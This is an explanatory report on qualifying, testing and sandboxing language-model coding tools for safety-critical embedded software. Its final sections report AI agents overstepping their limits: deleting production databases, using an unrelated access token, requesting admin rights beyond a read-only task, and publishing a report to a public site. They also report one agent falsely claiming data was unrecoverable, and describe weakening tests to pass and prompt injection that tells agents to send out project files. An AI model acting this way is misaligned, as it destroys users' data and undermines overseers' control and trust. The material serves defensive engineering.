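Some of these obstacles come from how the model is hosted rather than from the model itself. A company can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on its own computers. It can then freeze the model version, supporting software, hardware and settings. This prevents silent updates and lets the company test exactly what its engineers will use.

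Repeatable output takes a little more work. Setting the "temperature", which controls random sampling, to zero makes the model always pick the most likely next fragment. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study by Ouyang and colleagues that still found varying code at this setting. One known cause is that computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order may change which of two almost equally likely fragments the model picks. The order can change when requests are batched differently. A company that controls the whole machine can fix the order too, so variation is probably not a decisive reason against using a local model.

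*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) goes further and argues that runs need not be identical. A controlled process must define which variation is acceptable and what conditions a result must meet before it becomes the project's next accepted state. For the engine-speed check, versions that differ only in variable names would be acceptable, but a version that rejects 800 rpm would not. The argument is sound, but the paper is conceptual and leaves open how well a checker that is also probabilistic can enforce such limits.

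The harder problem is showing that the fixed model is right often enough for its output to go unchecked. Suppose the narrow task is to write range checks from a standard form that states the signal, its limits and the required reaction. If the company tries the model on 10,000 representative forms and finds no errors, the same kind of calculation as for failure-free test hours gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3 in 10,000. A project with 5,000 generated range checks could still contain one or two faulty ones. The estimate is also only valid if the project's forms resemble the test forms.

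Compiler tests are also finite, but the compiler's rules give engineers reason to expect it to treat similar programs alike. A frozen model will always give the same output for the same input, but a slightly different comment or signal name might change the code unexpectedly. If a task is narrow enough to specify completely, an engineer can write a conventional generator for it. A model is most useful for tasks too varied for such a generator, and validation is weakest for those tasks.

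A more promising option is to leave the model unqualified and qualify the tool that checks its output. In aviation this could also be much cheaper. A generator for Level A software whose output nobody verifies needs TQL-1, while a verification tool needs only TQL-4, even if the team uses its results to drop other work. But the code can still be wrong in ways the tool doesn't check. For example, a tool that proves the absence of memory errors would pass a function that wrongly rejects 800 rpm.

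### What regulators say

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". In its view, an organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

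This is close to the existing DO-178C rule, so a company does not need a new argument to use a model under that rule. The statement covers AI tools used by approved organisations in general and does not mention code generation. It comes from a position paper, not a rule, and "may not" leaves the decision to the framework for each field. A glance at the output before merging does not check it "fully and independently". The paper also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

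*Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers software that medical device manufacturers use in production or in their quality management system. It mentions AI tools and recommends matching the assurance effort to the harm that could follow if the software failed. The guidance would apply to a script that a model writes for a test station on an infusion pump's production line, but not to the code inside the pump, because it makes no recommendations on verifying or validating the design of device software. For that, FDA refers manufacturers to its older guidance on software validation, which is also nonbinding.

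### Draft standards on AI tools

The draft most relevant to AI-written code is ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI systems. According to the British standards body BSI, its scope includes using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". An appendix covers classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to June 2026 workshop slides from ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems. The series is unfinished. The ISO/IEC project record shows that the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

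Until its successor appears, the published document is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. Validas explains that the report separates AI that makes automated decisions during development (usage level B1) from AI that only assists engineers (B2), and treats B2 as one step less critical. A coding agent that changes files by itself would probably be B1, and a model that suggests code for an engineer to approve would be B2. Validas argues that companies can already use the tool methods in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 for both levels.

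Aviation's main draft, ED-324 (also known as ARP6983), deals with AI as a component rather than as a tool for writing code. Its title refers to aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning". SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026, but in early December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

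EASA released its own draft, Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA says the draft extends earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Most of the draft concerns AI in operation, although ELISA's slides also list it under AI-based tooling. EASA's formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says a later extension will cover generative AI.

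A company that wants to use a model now therefore has to work with the general rules for tools.

### The sceptics

Some safety engineers doubt that the general rules can accommodate language models at all. The question came up in July 2025 on the System Safety mailing list, where specialists discuss the standards. Chambers (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, argued that AI was replacing procedural code in safety-critical systems and that 50 years of safety frameworks were becoming irrelevant. Ladkin (2025), who runs a safety consultancy, replied that the standards were not going away.

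Ladkin gave a quick answer of "no" when asked whether code "developed" by a language model can satisfy IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262. IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and Ladkin argued that nobody would take seriously a model-generated claim to have met them all. As far as Ladkin knew, none of the standards provided for code generated by a language model.

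This is a strong objection to letting a model do the whole job. It is weaker against a team that uses a model to draft a function and then produces the required evidence itself, because the standards do not require a human to write the code. Ladkin put "developed" in quotation marks, which suggests that the objection may have been to letting a model do the whole job.

The objection applies with more force to *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025). Slotosch proposes using AI tools for architecture, code, tests and reviews, with very few human interventions, and validating the results with conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage. Slotosch acknowledges that the idea is mainly theoretical. Coverage shows which code the tests ran, not whether the tests' expected results were correct, so on its own it would be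 weak support for TD1.

*An LLM generated C compiler* (Derek Jones, February 2026) gives a concrete example for the same list. The compiler's source contained code presented as an optimisation, but it had no effect in a few basic tests. Jones remarked that noticing this takes a very different skill from writing the algorithm. A missing optimisation only makes a program slower. In the engine-speed function, the same kind of mistake could be an overheating check that cites the right requirement and looks correct to a reviewer but never takes effect.

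## Testing the model before adopting it

A tool's value to a team depends on how often it makes mistakes, although its classification under the safety standards does not. If a model gets one function in three wrong, engineers may spend longer repairing its code than they would have spent writing it themselves. A developer organisation should therefore test a model on the kind of work the organisation does and estimate its error rate before deciding whether to adopt it and how much checking to plan for. The estimate does not replace verification, because it cannot show that any particular function is correct.

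### Why public scores do not settle the question

Model providers usually advertise coding ability with scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks each come from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see.

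By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, one of which is leakage. Models train on public code, and the tasks and their solutions are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced the original fix or the exact task text for some tasks.

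The other problem was the tests. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. In another task, the tests required an unmentioned parameter called "edit_only", which GPT-5.2 identified from its memory of the project's release notes. That kind of recall raises a benchmark score, but in a safety-critical project it would produce code that can't be traced to any requirement.

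OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Overly strict tests and missing requirements make a model look worse than it is, while weak tests make it look better by letting incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

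Weak tests are a general problem with code from real projects. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found that generated code could pass a project's whole test suite without containing the requested fix or feature when the original change had added no test for it, so the researchers had to inspect the code by hand.

The benchmarks also use the wrong languages for most embedded work. SWE-Bench Pro covers Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Writing past the end of a list raises an error in Python, but writing past the end of an array in C can silently change another variable, so a model writing C needs to take precautions that these benchmarks barely test.

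Finally, a score depends on both the model and the setup it runs in. CAIS runs every model in the same simple agent, which can use only a terminal, whereas providers often use their own agents. A developer organisation will use a third setup, with its own compiler, coding rules and instructions.

### Success at least once and success every time

Many coding results use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. This measure suits a user who can recognise the right answer and discard the others. A safety-critical team often can't do this easily, because a wrong version of a function may look as good as a right one. The team needs to know the probability that all k tries succeed, which researchers write as pass^k.

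If the model succeeds on a task with probability p each time, and the tries are independent, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent try, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 65.6% chance of succeeding all four times. With ten tries, the chance that it succeeds every time falls to 35%.

Testers do not know p, so they run the model n times, count c successes, and calculate what would happen if they drew k of those n results at random. This gives estimates of 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If five of six answers are correct, pass@4 is 100%, because any four answers include a correct one, while pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

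*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared single-try accuracy with consistency across repeated tries in 18 models, including current ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. It used 544 questions that people find easy, written in groups of four close variants, and ran each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right on four tries each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew on this stricter measure, where Claude Opus 5.5 was 29.4 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.6 on single tries.

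The pattern of failure carries over to code, but the figures do not transfer directly. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If every question had been equally hard for it, it would have answered 91.5% of them (0.978^4) correctly on all four tries. The actual figure was 97.5%, because its failures were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. The formula p^k therefore applies to k tries at a single task, where p is the model's success rate on that task. A team that uses an average score for p will usually underestimate how often the model gets every try right.

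Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Generating a function several times and comparing the versions can expose the inconsistent errors, but not those the model makes every time. Comparing its output with that of another company's model may also miss errors that both models make. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

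Kelly and colleagues also found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail because it had solved a well-known version of the question or accepted a false premise. A model could plausibly make a similar mistake with a range check whose limits or response to an out-of-range value differ from the usual ones.

### Studies of embedded and automotive code

A few studies come closer to safety-critical work. Zinovyeva and colleagues tested models on AUMOVIO's production code. Umer counted breaches of the MISRA rules for C++, and Öztop (2026) did the same for C in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*. In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology ran generated driving functions in a simulator. In the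 newest study, *RealEmbedBench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from open-source embedded projects.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Did the researchers run the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinovyeva and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon Nova Pro | 822 functions (574 in C, 248 in C++) | No |
| Umer | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot | One request for checksum functions in C++ | They compiled it |
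| Öztop | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, a Claude Sonnet model, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Copilot | Two C functions, three runs each | Yes |
| Nouri and colleagues | GPT-4, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma, Mistral | Two driving functions in Python, 20 starts each | Yes, in simulation |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.7, StarCoder | 5,142 samples of several kinds | Only for translation between operating systems |

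All the model versions named in the table are now outdated, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a team could buy today. Even a recent study may use old models. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, report compilation failures of up to 46% across 5,000 tasks, but they tested CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, small models from 2023. The studies are more useful for what they show about measurement.

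In the AUMOVIO study's automatic checks, the models' C code broke fewer coding rules than code that AUMOVIO's own engineers had written for production vehicles. The models averaged between 1.22 and 1.80 breaches per function, and the engineers averaged 2.45. The engineers did better in C++, with 0.84 breaches per function compared with 1.25 to 2.88 for the models.

Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the models write better C. Their checkers search the text of a function for certain patterns, such as a test that a pointer is valid before the function uses it. The models add such tests everywhere. Engineers often leave one out because the calling function has already ensured that the pointer is valid, but a pattern search does not detect this. The extra tests also take up memory and make the timing harder to analyse. The models' prompts included the full rule sets used for scoring,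 while the engineers had written their code before the assistant existed.

No one compiled the generated functions or tested whether they met their requirements. This matters because the sample engine-speed check tests its pointers neatly and would probably score well, yet it skips the temperature check after a speed fault.

The nine developers in the pilot judged the assistant more cautiously than its scores would suggest. One said the output always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, and one said it never did. They rated the assistant 3.89 out of 5 overall. The study relied on a survey and did not record how much generated code the developers kept, so it cannot show whether the assistant saved them work.

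The MISRA studies have a related weakness. Umer asked each of five chatbots once for fully MISRA-compliant C++ code and found between 13 and 67 violations. DeepSeek had the fewest, but its code did not compile. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 12 came from a single line of test data. The chatbots also chose their own checksum algorithms, which makes the counts hard to compare.

Öztop improved on this by specifying the algorithms exactly, repeating each request three times and running the code. The easier task was a common checksum, and the models averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations on it. The harder one was a way of encoding data packets that needs careful handling of memory, and there the averages ran from 1.0 to about 15. Claude had the lowest count on the harder task, but only one of its three programs worked. ChatGPT averaged 5.3 violations and all three of its programs worked, although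 it also wrote a decoder that nobody had requested. (The study labels the Claude model "5.5 Sonnet", which looks like a slip, since Öztop generated the code in December 2025.)

Three runs per model are too few to rank the two models. Four of the six programs worked, and if the models were equally reliable, ChatGPT would get three of those four successes by chance one time in five. Still, the result shows that a team should never use rule violations as its only measure. A raw count also gives a second return statement, which breaks only an advisory rule, the same weight as pointer arithmetic that leads to an invalid address.

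Feeding the checker's warnings back to the model does not solve this. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that two older Qwen2.5 models removed the flagged pattern but often broke the program when the fix required restructuring. All three models tested tended to follow the checker's warnings even when the task required the flagged behaviour.

RealEmbedBench is much larger, but most of its marking is indirect. For code generation, Huang and colleagues used CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the output resembles a reference solution in wording, structure and data flow. Suppose the reference engine-speed check rejects values `< 800`, and a model writes `<= 800`. The two versions differ by one character and would score as nearly identical, but the second wrongly rejects exactly 800 rpm.

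For translation between operating systems, the researchers did run the code, with about three tests per function. They highlight an average pass rate of only 0.1667 for translation from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread. The benchmark contains only one function for that direction, so the figure appears to mean that one model in six translated it correctly. The results also call for caution because DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the test inputs and was one of the models tested.

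In the benchmark, the models benefited most consistently from seeing the code near the function they had to write. They described state machines, which define how a system moves between modes, fairly well but had clear difficulty turning the descriptions into code. A team whose software consists mostly of state machines should therefore test how well a model writes code for them.

In the Chalmers pipeline, a model wrote a controller from a written description, a simulator tested the controller's behaviour in traffic scenarios, and the model got one chance to correct the code using the test report. The two functions tested were adaptive cruise control, which is common in public code, and an unusual function that swerves around a vehicle when braking cannot prevent a collision. The swerving function had to pass seven scenarios, including one with a car blocking the escape lane.

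GPT-4 produced 11 fully successful cruise controllers, six at the first attempt and five after correction, but only two fully successful controllers for the swerve. Two of the five open models produced some successful cruise controllers, and none of the five succeeded at the swerve. Cruise control's greater familiarity may not explain the whole difference, because the swerve was also more complex. Even so, a team should not judge a model only by functions that have many public examples.

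The correction step helped less than one might expect. Nouri and colleagues analysed 20 corrections of the swerve function in detail. Six would not run or crashed in some scenarios, and the other 14 improved the share of passed tests by 9.2% on average. The pipeline kept only the best version.

That makes sense for early design work, which was the pipeline's purpose, but it is risky for judging a model. If the model makes 40 attempts at the same seven scenarios and the team keeps the best, that attempt may be tuned to those scenarios. The team can use tests that have given the model feedback to guide development, but it needs new tests for the final judgement.

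### Building a test from the team's own work

The studies suggest a fairly simple procedure. The team first lists the jobs it wants to give the model, such as range checks, state machines or diagnostic messages. It then draws tasks at random from past projects, in proportion to how much of each job it expects, and should draw extra tasks from rare but dangerous kinds of work. If someone enthusiastic about the model picks interesting examples instead, the resulting error rate will not be meaningful.

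For each task, the team removes the finished code and keeps what an engineer would have had, including the requirements, interfaces and neighbouring functions. If an agent will do the work, the team also has to remove the version history and any copies of the solution elsewhere in the project. When a company fine-tunes a model on its own code, near-duplicates of the test code can also leak answers, so holding back entire projects from training is safer than holding back individual functions.

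The test tasks have to stay secret. This is harder with a hosted model because every test sends the tasks to the provider, so the contract should forbid the provider from training on them. The team should also use a separate practice set to improve its prompts. If it adjusts the prompts until the model passes the secret tasks, passing is no longer good evidence that the model can handle new ones.

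Engineers then set the pass criteria before they see any output. For a C function, a sensible minimum is that the code compiles with the production settings, passes hidden tests, breaks no required rule and contains nothing unrequested. The checking can go further. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports running C code from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o through a compiler, a proof tool and static checks that the researchers had also used on human-written modules.

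The criteria must also cover cases where the model gives no answer. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts although the questions were harmless, and some smaller models ran out of space before answering. Because a refusal is safe but useless, the team might count it as a failure when measuring productivity and report it separately when measuring dangerous errors.

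Some tasks should have missing or contradictory requirements, because these are common in real projects and a good engineer stops and asks about them. They are defects in a public benchmark, and OpenAI counted them as such. The engine-speed check already contains one contradiction, between its diagram and its temperature requirement.

| Version of the engine-speed task | Correct result |
|---|---|
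| Complete, consistent requirements | Code that passes at 799, 800, 6000 and 6001 rpm and handles a failed temperature sensor |
| The same task with a lower limit of 750 rpm | Code that uses 750, even if 800 appears in neighbouring functions |
| No upper speed limit in the text | The model reports the gap and does not invent a limit |
| Text and diagram disagree about the temperature check | The model reports the conflict and waits for a decision |
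| The comment cites a requirement for a different function | The model reports the mismatch |

Without the complete versions as controls, a model that asked a question every time would pass. The close variants serve the same purpose as the groups of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, where most failing groups failed because of one variant out of four.

The team should run each task several times with the settings it will use in practice. If an agent will have access to a compiler and tests, it should have them in the trial too, and the team should grade its final output. Hidden tests can then show whether the agent solved the task or only passed the tests it could see.

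Finally, several engineers do the same tasks under the same criteria, and the people marking the results should not know who or what wrote each one. Without this comparison, a team can't tell whether a model's 2% failure rate is good, because people make mistakes on easy work too. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without tools, fewer than the best models did. But people and models found different kinds of question hard, so they could have the same error rate and still make different errors. The comparison should therefore record what went wrong as well as how often. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) turned the most frequent faults of six older models into a catalogue for human reviewers. A team can build its own catalogue from the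 failed tasks.

### How many tasks are enough

The calculation works as it does for failure-free test hours, with tasks in place of hours. If the model's true failure rate is q, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The team needs 299 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. After a trial of only 30 tasks without a failure, the team can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below 9.5%.

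If the model fails three tasks out of 300, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could well be higher. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which three or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time. The team finds it by solving this equation, in which i is the number of failures:

Σ (i = 0 to 3) C(300, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(300 − i) = 0.05

The answer is about 2.6%, so in a project with 1,000 similar functions, the engineers should be ready for up to about 26 faulty drafts on average.

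Requiring zero failures keeps the test short but rejects many good models. The following table assumes the team wants to show a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The team has to choose a row in advance. If it starts with 299 tasks, sees one failure and then adds tasks until the numbers look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Trying several models causes a similar problem. If five models each have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one completes 299 tasks without a failure is more than one in five. The team should therefore test the model it selects again on new tasks.

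All these calculations assume that the tasks are a random sample of the future work, that each result is independent of the others, that the model and its settings stay the same, and that the marking catches every failure. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, but the team can limit the errors that result.

Independence is the easiest assumption to break by accident. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks give 300 results, but if the model always succeeds or always fails on a given task, they are only as informative as 30. A common correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 results count as about 55. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that ρ can be close to 1 for the best models. Repeated runs help measure consistency, but only new tasks tighten the bound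 much.

A random sample can also miss a rare weakness. Suppose 5% of the tasks are state machines and the model fails on 10% of those. These failures add only half a percentage point to the overall failure rate. A test of 300 tasks would contain about 15 state machines, and the model would get all of them right about one time in five. If a fault in that code could injure someone, the team should test state machines separately and set a separate limit on their failure rate.

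Hidden tests can miss faulty functions, which makes the measured fault rate too low. If the tests detect only 80% of faulty functions, a measured upper bound of 1% on the fault rate should be raised to 1.25%. Engineers can estimate the detection rate by planting known faults, such as changing "less than 800" to "less than or equal to 800", and counting how many the tests find.

Even if the model passes every test, the reliability of the finished program depends on later checks. A failure rate below 1% per function may be excellent for a drafting assistant, but it is far too high for code that goes into an ASIL D system unchecked.

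### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and kind of work that was tested. The team should write down which changes require a new test, including at a minimum a new model version, prompt, tool or programming language.

A new model version should be tested before use, but a provider can also change a hosted model without changing its name. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because Google had retired it and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A developer organisation that had tested only Gemini 3.5 Flash would then have been using a model it had never tested. Developer organisations should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record the version named in each reply.

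Changing a model's settings can affect its performance as much as changing its version. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its score for consistent success on mathematical and algorithmic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. GPT-6 Astra's performance hardly changed overall. Lowering this setting to save money therefore calls for the same testing as installing a different tool.

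The evidence on prompts comes from older models but supports the same conclusion. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel and Zolfaghari, 2025) tested several models on the same automotive task, first with a one-line prompt, then with a standard list of vehicle signals added, and finally with a code skeleton as well. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o found a correct solution only with the most detailed prompt, and Codex never did. If a team shortens its prompt template or changes how it selects neighbouring code, its earlier test results may no longer hold.

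Results in one language do not carry over to another either. At AUMOVIO, the prompted version of Qwen3-32B had the fewest rule breaches in C. In C++, a version trained on the company's own code did best, though by small margins. A new compiler, coding standard or agent tool can also change the results.

The team doesn't need to run another 299 tasks immediately after every change. It can first run the old and new versions on the same tasks and examine where the results differ. Suppose the new version fails eight tasks that the old one passed, and passes two that the old one failed. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, so this result alone doesn't prove that the new version is worse. Engineers should still read all eight failures, because one new kind of dangerous error matters more than the difference between the two counts.

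For a hosted model, a small daily check is also worthwhile. If the failure rate suddenly rises to 10%, running 30 tasks that the model used to pass will reveal at least one failure 96% of the time. A rise from 1% to 2% would usually go unnoticed. The check is therefore good at catching a swapped model or a broken setting but not a slow decline, so the team still needs to run the full test at planned intervals. Each full test should include new tasks, since the old ones become less secret every time the team sends them outside the company.

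## Limiting what a coding agent can read, change and run

Testing a model mainly shows how good its finished code is, but a coding agent also runs commands, deletes files and installs software while it works. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the resulting code. Someone who reviews only the code will miss both, so the developer organisation has to limit what the agent can do.

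Written instructions don't reliably limit what a coding agent does. An agent will usually obey "do not touch the tests", but nothing forces it to. A reliable limit has to be enforced outside the model, for example by the operating system, the network or the agent's access rights.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software business community SaaStr was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. The agent could reach the live data because development and production shared one database, which SaaStr had not realised. The agent then wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that the user, Lemkin, recovered it manually.

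A separate development database would have prevented the deletion. Replit announced one within days, and its agent now reads production data through a read-only copy.

The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor code editor was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a password or key. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production database and its backups.

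PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data. Limiting the token to domains or keeping it out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion.

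Neither system was safety-critical, but a brake-controller project also has build servers, keys and test equipment that an agent could reach in the same way. PocketOS discovered its loss within minutes, whereas a changed compiler setting or a loosened test might go unnoticed until the product was in use.

### An isolated workspace and few permissions

The first safeguard is a sandbox, a restricted workspace that keeps the agent from reaching live systems. In an embedded project, these systems include the servers that release software or send updates to vehicles, and any test bench that drives real machinery. A wrong command to a test bench could start a motor while someone is standing next to it.

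Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The operating system confines the agent's commands, and any programs they start, to certain folders and approved network addresses. Both restrictions are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access could change system files and escape the sandbox. Sandboxing can also save time by reducing permission requests, which fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

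Teams should check what a sandbox covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, one of its sandbox options confines only shell commands, while the agent's built-in file tools still run directly on the computer. Isolation also takes work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes. Embedded projects may need more exceptions to the sandbox than most, because their compilers often contact a licence server and their tests may need a physical board.

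Inside the workspace, the agent should have only the permissions its task requires. It should have its own account, with rights that expire when the task ends. It may propose a change but not merge it, and it must not be able to grant new rights. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check blocked the attempt. The drawback of narrow permissions is that the agent gets stuck whenever a task turns out to need more, and someone then has to decide whether to allow it.

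### Network access, secrets and hidden instructions

An agent reads a lot of material that the team did not write, such as supplier documents, bug reports and the source code of libraries. An attacker can hide instructions in this material, for example to send the project's files to a certain address. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent. A database can treat a customer's name purely as data, even if the name contains a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions when it predicts the next piece of text. The article concludes that complete prevention may never be possible, and that designers should limit what a misled system can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a language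 model.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models when an automatic check reviewed their actions, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. But if the ten runs of a scenario usually end the same way, the Claude result only shows with 95% confidence that the success rate on similar attacks is below about 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

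The agent should have no network access, or access only to an approved list of addresses. This stops a misled agent from sending files to an attacker's server, and it also helps when there is no attacker. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An approved list without that site would have blocked this. The list must be short, because data can leave through any address on it that accepts uploads. The drawback is that the agent can't look up documentation online, so someone has to copy it into the workspace.

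Secrets such as passwords, access tokens and signing keys should stay outside the workspace. Signing keys matter most in embedded work, because many devices accept any update with a valid signature. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy, which checks the request, including which branch it would change, before adding the real credential. Someone has to build and maintain the proxy, and engineers have to clear old tokens out of project files.

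### Packages that do not exist

Programmers download much of their software as ready-made packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python, where anyone can upload one. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can upload a malicious package under one of these invented names and wait for a developer or an agent to install it.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on Python and JavaScript questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references were to packages that did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. Only 25 of 2,282 invented names were on a registry about six months later, at least one of them with malware, but an attacker needs only one name that models suggest often.

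Even a careful reader may not spot an invented package in a model's answer. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models responded to a single request for help with a nonexistent package as if it existed. Another model attributed an invented package to Microsoft, which would make a reader less likely to check. Confirming that a package exists is also not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half the names its detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

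A better control is an internal server that holds only packages the team has approved. The team pins each package to an exact version and records its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the contents change. The build rejects anything else. This matters even when the product is written in C, because Python scripts often build and test it, and a malicious package used by those scripts could alter the program after review. The drawbacks are that developers must wait for each new package to be approved, and security fixes don't arrive until someone updates the list.

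### Files the agent must not change

A sandbox protects everything outside the project folder, but the agent can still alter any writable file inside it. For example, it can make a failing test pass by weakening the test. The agent should therefore not be able to edit the requirements, acceptance tests, build settings, static analysis rules or its own permission settings.

The safest arrangement is to keep these files in a separate repository that the agent can only read. The official build then uses its own copies, so changing the agent's local copy has no effect. However, the agent can still edit the source code, where many static analysis tools let programmers switch off a warning with a comment. The official build should reject any new comment of this kind until an engineer approves it.

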